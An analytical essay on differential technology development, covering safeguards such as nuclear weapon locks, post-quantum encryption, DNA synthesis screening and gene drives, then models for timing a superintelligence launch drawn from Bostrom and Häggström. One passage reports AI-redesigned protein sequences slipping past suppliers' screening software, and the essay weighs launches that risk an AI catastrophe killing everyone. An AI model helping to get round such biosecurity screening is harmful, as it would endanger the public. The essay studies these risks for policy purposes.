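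People should also be able to test the safeguard against a standard that few dispute. Engineers can test whether a lock opens without its code, but they can't test in the same way whether a rule on human enhancement has kept society fair, because people disagree about what counts as fair.

Sarewitz and Nelson's remaining condition is that the work should improve an existing standardised technical core. Sandberg warns that if a safeguard needs entirely new tools, they may take too long, fail, or end up so specialised that few people use them.

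Differential development needs two more checks. The first is whether the safeguard can reach everyone exposed to the hazard. The value of partial coverage depends on the kind of danger. Perfect containment in 90 per cent of equally risky laboratories removes about 90 per cent of the risk from laboratory accidents. Checks at 90 per cent of suppliers may remove much less of the risk from somebody looking for a supplier who asks no questions, because that person needs only one of the remaining 10 per cent.

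The other check is whether the safeguard can be in place before the hazard arrives, which depends on how long it takes to distribute as well as to invent. Suppose a safeguard needs four years of research and then six years to reach its users, so it is in place in year 10. If the hazard is equally likely to arrive in any year from 6 to 15, it has a 40 per cent chance of arriving first. Cutting distribution to three years lowers that chance to 10 per cent, even if research goes no faster.

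Few safeguards pass every check, and a weak one may still be better than nothing. The checks are therefore more useful for showing where a safeguard is likely to fail than for ruling it out.

### Permissive action links on nuclear weapons

In June 1962, seventeen years after the United States first had nuclear weapons, President Kennedy ordered locks called permissive action links for those it kept in Europe. doc.surf's *Permissive action link*, a copy of a Wikipedia article, notes that the order did not cover weapons kept elsewhere. The locks addressed a direct cause of harm, because American inspectors had seen allied pilots sitting in aircraft loaded with working nuclear weapons, where the only sign of American control was one young sentry.

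The early locks were simple additions to a weapon's electrical circuits, and designers knew that a skilled person could wire around them. Later designs put the lock deep inside the weapon and made the weapon disable itself if someone tampered with it or entered too many wrong codes. Sandberg takes a general lesson from security engineering, that people should build protection in from the start rather than add it later. He argues that safety technologies that arrive late in a project often do very little because so many earlier decisions obstruct them.

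It is unclear how quickly the locks spread. doc.surf dates the end of the European programme to September 1962, only three months after Kennedy's order. But in 1974, during an armed quarrel between two NATO allies, the US Secretary of Defense learned that many tactical nuclear weapons still had no such lock, which is hard to reconcile with that date. Progress was slow across the stockpile as a whole, and most of the weapons had no coded locks throughout the 1960s, according to The Diplomat's *Dr Strangelove and the Insane Reality of Nuclear Command and Control* (2018).

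The famous story that the codes were all zeros comes from Bruce Blair, a Minuteman launch officer in the 1970s, who claimed that until 1977 the missiles were unlocked with 00000000 and that all the crews knew it. The US Air Force denied this, telling Congress that no such code had ever enabled or launched a Minuteman. Blair (2015) replied by quoting a 1973 technical manual in which eight zeros were the normal setting of the code switches, and added that the launch checklist had no step for entering anything else. The manual is good evidence that the switches were set to zero from day to day. The claim that they also stayed at zero during a launch rests partly on an inference from the checklist and partly on Blair's memory.

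But even with a random code, the lock could not have stopped launch crews who had the code with them. Blair also quotes Strategic Air Command, which ran the missiles. According to its declassified history for 1977, it needed to remove the unlocking code from the launch control centres to end their ability to launch independently. If the crews had the code until then, the safeguard was a rule that two people had to be present, and Blair says crews had long broken it by sleeping on duty.

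Strategic Air Command preferred a weak lock because, according to an earlier account by Blair that *How likely is a failure of nuclear deterrence* reproduces, it worried less about unauthorised launches than about a safeguard getting in the way of a wartime order. By Blair's later account, the command strengthened the lock in 1977 because doing so would let it save money by using fewer crews. Those crews would need to be allowed to nap, which meant relaxing the two-person rule, and the command needed a technical barrier to make up for that.

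### Encryption that quantum computers cannot break

Much of the internet relies on public-key encryption, which lets two strangers agree on a secret over an open line. The older systems depend on problems that would take an ordinary computer far too long to solve, such as finding the prime factors of a very large number. In 1994 Peter Shor showed that a large enough quantum computer could find those factors quickly. The safeguard is a replacement, usually called *post-quantum encryption*, which depends on other mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly with a quantum computer. It runs on ordinary computers, so people can adopt it before anyone builds a quantum computer that could break the older systems.

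The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) invited proposals for quantum-resistant cryptography in 2016 and published its first three standards in August 2024, before any publicly known quantum computer could break the encryption in use. Sandberg calls this a clear example of differential technology development. He expects quantum computers to crack nearly all current encryption, which is a little too strong, since systems in which both sides already share a key mostly need only a longer key. But people use public-key systems, which quantum computers could break, to set up those shared keys, so the problem is still very broad.

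Post-quantum encryption does well on most of the checks. It removes the weakness itself and fits into existing software. Success is harder to measure, because nobody can prove that a clever attack will never turn up, but researchers can try to break the candidates in public. In 2022, two researchers used an ordinary computer to break SIKE, a candidate that NIST was still considering. This was an encouraging result for the public testing process, because they found the flaw before SIKE had become a standard.

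The new encryption's weak point is that it can't protect messages an eavesdropper has already copied. The cryptographer Michele Mosca expressed the problem as an inequality. Let *x* be the number of years a secret must last, *y* the years it takes to move to the new encryption, and *z* the years until a code-breaking machine exists. If *x* + *y* is greater than *z*, some secrets will come out too early. Suppose the move takes eight years and the machine arrives in twenty. A bank password that matters for one year is safe, because 1 + 8 is less than 20. But a medical record that must stay private for twenty-five years could become readable five years too soon if it is sent today, and thirteen years too soon if it is sent under the old system just before the move is complete.

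Whether this safeguard came first therefore depends on how long the information must stay secret. There is probably still time for most everyday transactions, but the deadline for secrets that have to last for decades may have passed before NIST published anything.

### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

A company that makes DNA to order can compare each requested sequence with those of dangerous pathogens and toxins, and check who the customer is. This screening blocks an early step towards making a dangerous organism and builds on software that suppliers already use. But screening came after the hazard. Researchers announced in 2002 that they had made poliovirus from synthetic DNA, and the US government first issued guidance on screening in 2010. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026) describes that guidance as a voluntary best practice.

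Turning screening into a rule took another sixteen years. In April 2024 the White House published a framework requiring anyone who received federal money for life sciences research to buy synthetic nucleic acids from suppliers that screened. An executive order in May 2025 told agencies to revise or replace it, according to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* reports that the replacement came on 5 November 2026, fifteen months after the order's deadline. It takes full effect in October 2027.

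Under the new policy, researchers with federal life sciences funding must buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from certified suppliers. These suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the units of DNA and RNA, with software that NIST has verified. They must also verify their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding immediately and be ineligible for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution.

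王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, summarises a report in *Science* and presents the policy as a change from voluntary to compulsory screening. On paper, the 2024 framework had already made screening a condition of funding. The larger change is that the government will test the screening instead of taking suppliers' word for it. Drew Endy, a Stanford University bioengineer quoted by 王, calls this real progress.

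The main gap in the policy is coverage, since it doesn't bind privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. A supplier that sells only to them has little reason to pay for screening, and firms that do screen have to compete with it. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University points out in 王's report that the policy applies only in the United States, and that synthesis isn't the only way to alter DNA. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, is more hopeful about other countries. She describes parallel efforts in Britain, the European Union and New Zealand, and suggests that foreign suppliers may adopt screening without a treaty, to keep access to American customers.

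Benchtop synthesisers, which make DNA inside a laboratory, raise the same difficulty as the copied messages. NTI reports that the new policy covers machines that run only jobs authorised by a verified screener, apart from limited offline use under set conditions. But Gronvall notes that the policy applies to newly made machines, and many older ones are already in laboratories. The policy encourages but does not require manufacturers to buy back or exchange these older machines.

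Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, want more than 80 per cent of providers to screen orders and customers by 2030, and 90 per cent to identify dangerous sequences correctly in realistic tests. They also want screening to add little cost or delay for honest customers, and dishonest ones to be unable to tell which providers are lax. If the 90 per cent refers to the providers that screen, a dangerous order sent to a random provider would be caught about 72 per cent of the time. Someone who could try five providers would get past at least one of them about 81 per cent of the time, but only 28 per cent of the time if the first refusal led to an arrest. Reporting flagged orders could therefore matter as much as catching a few more dangerous ones, if somebody acts on the reports.

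Congress could close much of the American gap. A Senate bill introduced in January 2026 would direct the Commerce Department to require gene synthesis providers to screen their orders and customers, according to Bergeson & Campbell's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*, and the House has a similar bill. In mid-November NTI was still urging Congress to combine the two into one law. Until Congress does, a future administration can revise the current policy, and NIST's part in that policy depends on funding that Endy says the agency may not get.

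### Gene drives

A gene normally passes to about half of an animal's offspring. A gene drive copies itself onto the partner chromosome, so nearly all the offspring inherit it. Suppose a drive starts on 1 per cent of the relevant chromosomes in a large population that mates at random, always copies itself successfully and does its carriers no harm. The share of chromosomes without it is squared each generation, falling from 0.99 to 0.98 to 0.96. After nine generations it is below 1 per cent. Real drives would usually be slower, because copying sometimes fails and resistance can evolve, but the example shows why a small release could have large effects. A drive might end malaria in a region by suppressing the mosquitoes there, but it might also spread to places where nobody had agreed to it.

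Kevin Esvelt, who was working with the geneticist George Church, realised that the gene-editing tool CRISPR would make such drives much easier to build. According to *Draft for comment*, an essay on safety and progress, he thought through as many forms of misuse as he could before telling even Church. He and his colleagues then published the idea in 2014, together with possible safeguards, before anyone had reported a working CRISPR-based drive. Esvelt favoured openness partly because a drive spreads slowly, over generations, and because other scientists could detect it in an organism's DNA and build a second drive to overwrite it.

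Overwriting would be only a partial remedy, because it would leave the second drive in the wild population and could not bring back the animals the first had killed. Sandberg describes a wider effort, the Safe Genes programme at DARPA, an American military research agency. The programme sought ways to reverse gene editing, inhibit it and clean up after engineered organisms had escaped.

Self-limiting designs are meant to prevent the spread in the first place. In a daisy-chain drive, which Esvelt's group proposed in 2016, the parts sit at separate places in the genome and each helps the next one to spread. Nothing helps the first part, so it becomes rarer as carriers breed with wild animals, and eventually the whole drive stops spreading. This built-in safeguard acts directly on the feature that makes drives dangerous, but it also limits the benefit. A local drive might be enough to clear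 an island of rats, but a campaign against malaria across much of Africa would need far more releases than it would with a drive that kept spreading. A self-limiting design also protects against an honest scientist's mistake more than against somebody who wants the drive to spread, since that person could build the ordinary kind.

So far, safeguards for gene drives are ahead of deployment. By 2025 nobody had released an engineered gene drive into the wild. The research group Target Malaria had released modified mosquitoes without a drive in Burkina Faso, first in 2019, but the government halted the group's work there in August 2025. The safeguards are largely ahead of field use only, since laboratories have built working drives in yeast, flies and mosquitoes. Self-limiting drives are as untested in the wild as other drives.

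### Safeguards that need the hazard

Sometimes people can develop a safeguard only by studying the hazardous technology. *Safety regulators* gives nuclear chain reactions as an example. Scientists learned to control them by calculation and experiment before putting them to use, but the experiments were chain reactions too. A commenter on the essay adds that most precautions come from learning by doing, which is how electrical wiring became safe, but doubts that this would work for rare and very severe risks.

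One reply is that researchers can often study a weaker version of the hazard, as in the proposal to grow ordinary bacteria on mirror nutrients. DNA screening provides another example. According to the Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable*, a study in Science in October 2025 found that some protein sequences redesigned by AI could get past suppliers' screening software. The researchers had to think like attackers to find this weakness, but they did their tests on computers, and nobody had to make a dangerous organism. They did not show that the redesigned proteins would be dangerous. Screening companies wrote and distributed fixes before the paper came out. The fixes help only suppliers that install them, and new design methods may produce new weaknesses.

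Another reply is to choose a safeguard broad enough to be developed without the worst version of the hazard. For research that makes pathogens more dangerous, Sandberg suggests speeding up universal vaccines against the whole class of pathogens concerned. Gronvall calls for more spending on vaccines and hospital preparedness, which are similarly broad because they would also help against a natural pandemic. Such measures tend to be slow and expensive, and a broad vaccine may fail against an unusual engineered strain.

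Where neither reply is available, the decision depends heavily on whether the hazard would arise without the research. Suppose other people will create it, with an expected loss of 100 units, and that research on it has a 50 per cent chance of producing a safeguard that removes 60 per cent of the loss. The research is then worth 30 units before counting its own dangers. A 1 per cent chance of an accident causing a loss of 1,000 units would reduce that to 20, and a 3 per cent chance would reduce it to zero. But if nobody else was going to create the hazard, there is no loss to prevent, and the research adds only danger. The case for defensive research is therefore much weaker for mirror bacteria, which nobody can yet make, than for pathogens that already circulate.

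### Safeguards that hasten the hazard

Safety work can also make a hazardous technology more attractive, so that it arrives sooner. Permissive action links, which are locks on nuclear weapons, made each weapon less dangerous, but the American military came to accept them partly because they let it disperse its weapons more widely in a crisis without losing control of them.

Nielsen thinks that work on technical alignment speeds up the development of more powerful AI. Technical alignment aims to make AI systems do what their users intend, within limits that society accepts. Systems that behave well appeal more to consumers, and often to governments and the media. Companies have good reason to fix a system that insults customers or ignores their instructions, because customers notice. Customers are much less likely to notice that the same system could help somebody discover a new weapon. The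 money from safe early products also pays for later ones that may be far more dangerous.

The size of this effect matters more than its existence. If a safeguard removes 40 per cent of the harm from each use of a technology, and people then use it twice as much, total harm rises by 20 per cent. That may still be worthwhile, since the benefits double too, but not if the remaining harm includes an irreversible catastrophe. A safeguard that removed 90 per cent of the harm from each use would lower total harm unless use rose at least tenfold. These percentages have to cover all the harm, including the kinds that customers don't see, and Nielsen worries that the safeguards companies like best do little about those.

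Nielsen thinks alignment work may be necessary for safety in the long run, and he does not conclude that people should stop doing it, provided that work on the rest of the problem, including laws, institutions and society's defences, advances about as fast. He thinks technical progress now speeds up the market and leaves governments to catch up, and he would like progress on governance to set the pace instead. Sandberg is more favourable to technical safety work. He thinks people are unlikely to give up AI because it is so desirable, and that finding ways to make it safe is the most plausible way to avoid the danger. If he is right that AI will come anyway, alignment work can have only a limited effect on when it arrives. Nielsen's argument from incentives gives a reason to expect alignment work to bring AI somewhat sooner, but does not show whether the difference is months or many years.

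The problem is smaller for safeguards that customers don't want. Screening DNA orders adds cost and offers most buyers nothing they would pay for, so it is unlikely to make synthetic DNA spread faster. For the same reason, some suppliers won't screen orders unless a rule requires it. Nielsen calls this the non-market part of safety and points out that many car companies long opposed seat-belt laws.

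A safeguard that does hasten deployment leaves less time for other safety work. If that work lowers the remaining risk by 10 per cent each year, five more years of it would lower the risk by about 41 per cent. A new safeguard that brings deployment forward by five years must therefore remove at least that much of the risk for people to be as well protected on the day of release.

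## Calculating how long to wait when safety work lowers the risk

The basic test for waiting assumed that a safeguard arrives all at once, on a date people can estimate. But researchers often make a technology safer gradually, by finding and fixing one fault after another, so no date is clearly the right one to stop. People then have to decide when the safety gained from another year of work no longer justifies the delay.

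### The timing rule

Suppose launching a technology is a single irreversible step that either succeeds or ends in catastrophe. Let *r0* be the chance of catastrophe if people launch today. Safety work lowers that chance at a rate *k*, so after *t* years it is *r*(*t*) = *r0* × exp(−*kt*). The background hazard *m* is the chance each year of losing everything a successful launch would have brought.

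The chance of getting through *t* years of waiting is exp(−*mt*). If nearly all the value lies after a successful launch, the best date is the one that maximises the overall chance of reaching it:

exp(−*mt*) × (1 − *r*(*t*))

Setting the derivative to zero gives the answer, but comparing the gain and the cost of waiting slightly longer gives the same answer and shows why it is right. When the risk is *r*, safety work adds about *k* × *r* a year to the chance that a launch succeeds. The background hazard takes away about *m* × (1 − *r*) a year, because losing the future only matters in the cases where the launch would have gone well. Waiting is worthwhile while the gain is larger than the loss. The two are equal when

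*r* = *m* / (*m* + *k*)

People should therefore launch once the risk has fallen to this level, or immediately if it is already lower. Reaching that level takes ln(*r0* × (*m* + *k*) / *m*) / *k* years.

If the launch risk is 50 per cent today, the background hazard is 2.5 per cent a year and *k* = 0.2, then at first each year of waiting adds about 10 percentage points to the chance of success through safety work and subtracts 1.25 through the background hazard. The gain shrinks as the launch risk falls, and the best time to launch is when that risk reaches 0.025 / 0.225, or 11 per cent, after about 7.5 years. Waiting that long raises the overall chance of success from 50 to 74 per cent.

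Because *k* is a continuous rate, it is slightly larger than the proportion by which the risk falls each year. A *k* of 0.2 means the risk falls by 18 per cent a year. In the following table, the launch risk and background hazard stay the same and only the speed of safety progress changes.

| *k* | Fall in risk each year | Best wait | Risk at launch | Overall chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
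| 0.02 | 2% | None | 50% | 50% |
| 0.05 | 5% | 8.1 years | 33% | 54% |
| 0.083 | 8% | 9.3 years | 23% | 61% |
| 0.2 | 18% | 7.5 years | 11% | 74% |
| 1 | 63% | 3.0 years | 2.4% | 90% |
| 5 | 99% | 11 months | 0.5% | 97% |

The wait is short when safety work progresses either very slowly or very quickly. At *k* = 0.02, a year of work adds only 1 percentage point to the chance of success while the background hazard removes 1.25, so waiting is a net loss from the first day. At *k* = 1, most of the work is finished after three years and little risk remains to remove. The wait is longest at rates in between, where progress is fast enough to justify waiting but slow enough to take a long time. A short wait can therefore mean either that a technology has become safe or that nobody knows how to make it safer.

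People don't need to find the exact best date. In the example with *k* = 0.2, launching after four years gives a 70 per cent chance of success and launching after eleven gives 72 per cent, compared with 74 per cent at the best time. The rule is far more sensitive to the background hazard.

### Whose losses count as background hazard

A background hazard of 2.5 per cent a year is roughly that of an individual who can expect to live another forty years. The hazard that humanity as a whole will not survive until the launch is much smaller, since people who die usually leave others behind. With a hazard of 0.1 per cent a year and *k* = 0.2, the risk has to fall to 0.5 per cent before launch, which takes about 23 years. Launching after 7.5 years instead would reduce humanity's overall chance of success from 97 per cent to 88 per cent.

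The rule is a special case of a model that D. Binder published in 2021 to find the launch date that maximizes humanity's chance of surviving and obtaining a superintelligence that shares its aims. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, says the best moment in that model is when the proportional rate of safety improvement equals the background hazard. Safety improvement here has to mean the proportional rise in the chance of success, 1 − *r*. A reader who took it to mean the proportional fall in the risk would compare *k* with *m* directly and get the wrong date.

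The model also shows why a rational but selfish actor might launch too early. Suppose *k* is 0.1. With a background hazard of 0.1 per cent a year, humanity should launch when the risk has fallen to about 1 per cent. A government that sees a 1 per cent chance each year of its own destruction in a nuclear war, and considers only that hazard, should launch when the risk has fallen to about 9 per cent.

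Suppose a new safety technique cuts the risk from 15 to 5 per cent, which is below the government's limit but still above humanity's, and the government launches at once. Without the technique, the government would have waited five years and then launched at 9 per cent. Publishing the technique therefore makes things worse only if somebody would have used those five years to stop the launch or to persuade the government to wait longer.

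In *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, McAleese (2022) used figures from Toby Ord's *The Precipice* to estimate that humanity's state risks, such as asteroids, nuclear war and climate change, add up to about 0.003 per cent a year. He guessed that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50 per cent chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each year of safety research would lower this by about 1 percentage point. On those figures, a year's delay removes about 300 times as much risk as it adds.

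But McAleese thinks the larger danger comes from other new technologies, such as engineered pathogens. The estimates he uses for their risk total about 8 per cent over a century. Spread evenly, that is a little under 0.1 per cent a year, close to the lower hazard in the example above. The risk would not be spread evenly, because a danger such as cheap engineered pandemics begins when somebody makes it possible. McAleese therefore thinks superintelligence should come sooner if it could protect people from these technologies and their combined risk is large enough.

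If safety improves by 1 percentage point a year, as he guesses, the best time to launch depends heavily on whose losses count. When the background hazard is 0.1 per cent, waiting is well worth it, because it loses at most 0.1 of a point a year. When the hazard is 2.5 per cent, waiting loses 1.25 points in the first year and more later, so an immediate launch is better. Two people who agree on every fact about the technology can therefore differ by fifty years on when to use it.

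### Bostrom's calculation for people alive today

Bostrom asks when it would be best to launch superintelligence on a *person-affecting* view, which he takes to count only the interests of people who already exist. He leaves the *impersonal* view, which would also count people who might live later, for future work. He compares the launch to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease. He notes that about 170,000 people die every day, so people are not safe in a world without superintelligence.

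His simplest model is a choice between launching now and never launching. World life expectancy at birth is about 73 and the median age is a little over 30, so he gives the average person 40 more years without superintelligence. He supposes that after a successful launch, medicine could hold everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07 per cent, which would give people an average of about 1,400 more years. A launch with a chance *x* of killing everyone therefore raises life expectancy if (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which holds for any *x* below 97 per cent.

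If superintelligence extended the 40 remaining years of life to only 60, the limit would be one third. If life after a successful launch were twice as good as life today, that limit would rise to 66.7 per cent, and the 97 per cent limit would rise to 98.6 per cent. The 97 per cent figure therefore comes almost entirely from the assumption that superintelligence would defeat ageing.

Bostrom then assumes that safety work lowers the risk over time. His formula is the timing rule above, except that it also counts the years people live before the launch and the deaths that continue after it. The best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to (*m* − *m1*) / (*m* + *k*), where *m1* is the yearly chance of death after success. Because *m1* is tiny, the answer hardly changes. In the example with *k* = 0.2, the wait of 7.5 years grows by about two months.

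*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* next adds three refinements. Discounting gives less weight to life-years further in the future. A quality adjustment makes each year after success worth more than a year now. Risk aversion is included because few people would accept a coin toss between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying at once. The table below shows the paper's waits for an initial risk of 50 per cent. Each column keeps the refinements of the one before it.

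| Fall in risk each year | Life-years only | 3 per cent discounting | Life twice as good | Risk aversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Never launch | Launch now | Launch now |
| 0.1% | Launch now | 142 years | Launch now | 1.9 years |
| 1% | Launch now | 29 years | Launch now | 4.4 years |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 6.7 years | 8.4 years |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3.9 years | 3.2 years | 3.6 years |
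| 90% | 1.7 years | 1.7 years | 1.5 years | 1.6 years |

The refinements hardly matter when safety work lowers the risk by half or more each year, but when it lowers the risk by only 1 per cent a year, they move the best deployment date from today to 29 years away and back again.

Discounting has such a large effect because it removes most of the benefit of a successful launch. At 3 per cent a year, an expected 1,400 years of life are worth about 33 years today, and an expected 40 years are worth about 18. A successful launch then makes life less than twice as valuable, instead of 35 times as valuable. The highest acceptable risk in a choice between launching now and never launching falls from 97 to 44 per cent. Bostrom concludes that discounting rarely leads to very long delays unless the rate is quite high. That is true when safety progress is fast, but his results show delays of decades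 at 3 per cent when progress is slow and the initial risk is 50 per cent or more.

The quality adjustment has the opposite effect. If life after success is much better than life now, an impatient person wants it to begin soon, so discounting can even bring the best date forward. Once the later life is good enough, though, making it a thousand times better changes little, because only the chance of living to see it still matters.

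The risk can still be high at the optimal date. With all three refinements and the risk falling by 10 per cent a year, the best wait is 8.4 years, and the launch still has a 21 per cent chance of killing everyone. If the risk falls by 1 per cent a year, the chance at the best date is 48 per cent. "Optimal" in this model means only that launching at any other time would be worse, on average, for the people now alive.

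### A short pause after the capability exists

Safety progress is unlikely to be steady. Until a superintelligence or something close to it exists, researchers have to work on weaker systems and guess which methods will carry over. Once it exists, they can study it directly in confined conditions and perhaps use it to help with the research. Bostrom expects a burst of progress at that point, then a slowdown as researchers use up the easier improvements. He therefore separates the time before the system exists from a deliberate pause between development and deployment.

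In one of his scenarios, the system already exists and the risk falls by 70 per cent a year for about three and a half months, by 25 per cent a year for the next year, by 5 per cent a year for five years, and by 2 per cent a year after that. The timing rule gives a separate launch level for each stage. The figures below are for a background hazard of 2.5 per cent and an initial risk of 50 per cent.

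| Stage of the pause | Fall in risk each year | Launch if the risk is below | Risk at the end of the stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 0.3 years | 70% | 2% | 35% |
| Next year | 25% | 8% | 26% |
| Next 5 years | 5% | 33% | 20% |
| After that | 2% | 55% | Keeps falling |

During the first two stages the risk stays well above the launch level, so it is better to wait. When the third stage begins, progress slows and the launch level jumps to 33 per cent. The risk has already fallen to 26 per cent, so the best pause ends there, after 1.3 years. Bostrom's fuller model, which includes the three refinements, gives the same pause. For an initial risk of 5 per cent he gets 3.6 months, and for 80 per cent 6.3 years. Each of these pauses ends when a stage of faster progress ends.

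Changes in ordinary mortality move these dates. If medicine cut everyone's risk of death to that of a healthy 20-year-old before the launch, far fewer people would die during the wait. The best pause for an initial risk of 50 per cent would then rise from 1.3 to 6.3 years, or to 14.9 years with a discount rate of 1.5 per cent instead of 3. Mortality could also rise, which would shorten the best pause, for example if AI short of superintelligence helped people make biological weapons. Bostrom thinks a sudden change in mortality around the time of the launch is more likely to be a rise.

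He also asks what would happen if people could bring the capability forward. Suppose it would normally take five years to arrive, with the risk falling by 5 per cent a year until then. If the initial risk is 50 per cent, the best choice in his model is to skip those five years and then pause for 1.3 years, an approach he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

The timing rule shows how much this advice depends on the pause. With a background hazard of 2.5 per cent, the overall chances of success are:

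| Pause after the capability exists | Capability now | Capability in 5 years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 54% |
| 3.6 months | 65% | 64% |
| 1.3 years | 72% | 68% |

Hurrying helps only if the developer then pauses for long enough. Bostrom writes that it is unclear which AI developer is ahead, and that any lead is only a few months. A developer that can pause only for as long as its lead lasts may therefore gain little or nothing by hurrying. If the calculation uses humanity's hazard of 0.1 per cent a year, the slower path is better even with a pause of 1.3 years, by 79 per cent to 74.

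The result also depends on the fast stages being equally productive whether or not researchers have spent five years preparing for them. Skipping the early work would do more harm than the model predicts if that work produces the tools and trained people that make the later rapid progress possible, and less if it mostly concerns systems that turn out to be irrelevant.

Bostrom says his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy, partly because a badly designed pause could do more harm than good. He also works out a version in which developers test the system during the pause and use the results to decide when to launch.

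### How strong the assumptions are

Bostrom gives everyone a constant 2.5 per cent chance of dying each year because that produces an average of 40 more years of life. But about 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year, which is roughly 0.8 per cent of the world's population. The current rate is lower because most people are not close to death, and their risk will rise later in life. His constant rate therefore overstates deaths in the first years of waiting by a factor of about three.

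With a hazard of 0.8 per cent, the wait in the original example with *k* = 0.2 rises from 7.5 to about 13 years. In the staged example, the launch level for the third stage falls from 33 to about 13 per cent, so the best pause lasts 6.3 years instead of 1.3. The corrected waits are somewhat too long, because today's population will die at a higher rate as it ages. Even so, the error in the original figures is large enough to matter, and it comes from a simplification unrelated to ethics.

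Bostrom also assumes that the gain depends on superintelligence. He agrees that the best date could be much later if ordinary medicine, or AI short of superintelligence, greatly slowed ageing. For instance, if people became confident that ageing would slow by 90 per cent within five years, fifty more years of safety work would harm them less than ten years of waiting would today. But he treats this as a separate scenario and does not estimate how likely it is. Someone who thinks there is a reasonable chance of it should want a longer wait than his main results show.

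The model also assumes that everyone shares in the benefits. A launch that gave 1,400 years to a tenth of humanity and nothing to the rest would raise average life expectancy from 40 years to 176. The highest acceptable risk would still be 77 per cent, but nine people in ten would face that risk for no benefit. The model also leaves out outcomes worse than death, and even a small chance of them could count heavily against an early launch.

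In a footnote, Bostrom says that the probability of catastrophe could more generally be the expected fraction of humanity that dies. This raises a different problem, because the model then treats a 50 per cent chance that everybody dies as equal to the certain death of half of humanity. Few people would let a developer kill four billion people so that the other four billion could live much longer. Someone can reasonably answer that an equal risk for everyone is fairer than deliberately choosing victims, but that answer relies on fairness, which the calculation doesn't include.

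### Häggström's criticism and Bostrom's replies

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Häggström reads the paper as mostly a case for rushing ahead, and he was shocked that a philosopher known for his work on human extinction had written it. He is right that some of the results are extreme. With no safety progress and no discounting, an immediate launch is best even at a 95 per cent risk. But "full speed ahead" doesn't describe the results as a whole, because if the initial risk is 50 per cent and safety work lowers it by 10 per cent a year, the best wait is about seven to eleven years under every set of refinements in the table above.

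Häggström's main objection is that Bostrom counts only people alive today. He accuses Bostrom of setting himself up for a motte-and-bailey tactic, in which someone spreads a bold claim and retreats to a modest one when challenged. The bold claim would be that the world should hurry, and the modest one only that hurrying follows from one moral view. He holds Bostrom responsible for choosing to publish this half of the analysis first.

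Bostrom had answered similar complaints from readers in the discussion below *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He said he would not argue that the person-affecting view is correct, or that he would endorse it all things considered. He thinks it may be one component of a more plausible view, and that it is worth working out the components one at a time when a subject is complicated. When a reader predicted that people would quote the paper loosely to argue for acceleration, he agreed this was plausible and said the same had happened to much of his other writing.

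This is a good defence of the calculation, but a weaker one of how the paper presents it. The title and introduction state the restriction, but the abstract opens by saying without qualification that developing superintelligence is like surgery for a fatal condition. That is true for an individual but not for humanity, which can outlive all its present members.

Another reader objected that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have risked everything on a slim hope of immortality. The strength of this objection depends on how slim the hope was. Bostrom's simplest model requires at least a 3 per cent chance of success, which rules out mere superstition. But under the model, a generation with a 5 per cent chance of success should have accepted a 95 per cent chance of extinction. If several generations in a row had done so, almost certainly nobody would be alive today.

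Häggström also objects that the paper counts people's well-being rather than what they want. He thinks the average person, offered a lifespan of a thousand years, would not accept even a 1 per cent chance of an AI catastrophe in 2030. He gives no survey to support this, and people do accept small risks of death for much smaller benefits. But many people also care what happens after they die. Bostrom argues that concern for others mostly cancels out, because old people want their grandchildren to be safe and young people want their grandparents to live. Häggström answers that this covers only the living and leaves out his own concern for future generations. Bostrom told readers that a wish for the world not to end belongs in the impersonal analysis, which he had set aside.

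The timing rule gives a rough idea of how much this omission matters. Suppose someone cares equally about living to see a successful launch and about humanity achieving one, and the background hazard is 2.5 per cent for the first and 0.1 per cent for the second. At an initial risk of 50 per cent and *k* = 0.2, the concern for humanity raises the best wait from 7.5 to about 11 years. If safety progress is slower, at *k* = 0.05, the best wait rises from 8 to about 22 years.

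Häggström also complains that Bostrom says nothing about consent. He accepts that requiring everyone's agreement would amount to a complete ban, but he thinks the consent of a solid majority of the world's population is a reasonable minimum before anybody takes such a step. When a reader raised a related point about the surgery comparison, Bostrom replied that one can analyse the consequences of a choice without settling who should make it. He also thinks the processes that decide the outcome will probably be neither morally ideal nor fully legitimate.

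It is fair to separate the analysis from the authority to act on it, and a patient needs to know the odds before consenting to surgery. But the comparison with surgery fails because people would be choosing for one another. Bostrom points out that the old and the sick should want an earlier launch than the young and healthy. At *k* = 0.2 and an initial risk of 50 per cent, someone who expects ten more years of life should want to wait about two years, and someone who expects seventy should want to wait about ten. Any date would leave some people with a risk or a delay that is against their interest. Better estimates of the risk would not remove that conflict, so people need an accepted way to decide.

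### When future generations count

Bostrom reached a very different result in his 2003 paper *Astronomical Waste*. He later summarized it as showing that even very long delays in technological development can in theory be best from an impersonal point of view, if they lower the risk of human extinction. The two papers don't contradict each other, because they count different people.

Suppose humanity could flourish for a billion years after a successful launch, and every year matters equally. A delay of a thousand years would then lose one millionth of the total, so it would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk of extinction by more than one in a million. Each year of delay would lose about a billionth of the total, so in the timing rule the lost years alone would count as a background hazard of about one in a billion a year.

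In practice, the danger that something else destroys humanity in the meantime limits how long it makes sense to wait. A hazard of 0.003 per cent a year adds up to about 3 per cent over a thousand years, far more than the loss from starting late. McAleese nevertheless thinks a thousand-year delay could be acceptable if that were the only other hazard, but not once he includes the dangers from new technologies. The calculation also assumes that people use the time well. If safety work stops making progress after fifty years, the other 950 years only add risk.

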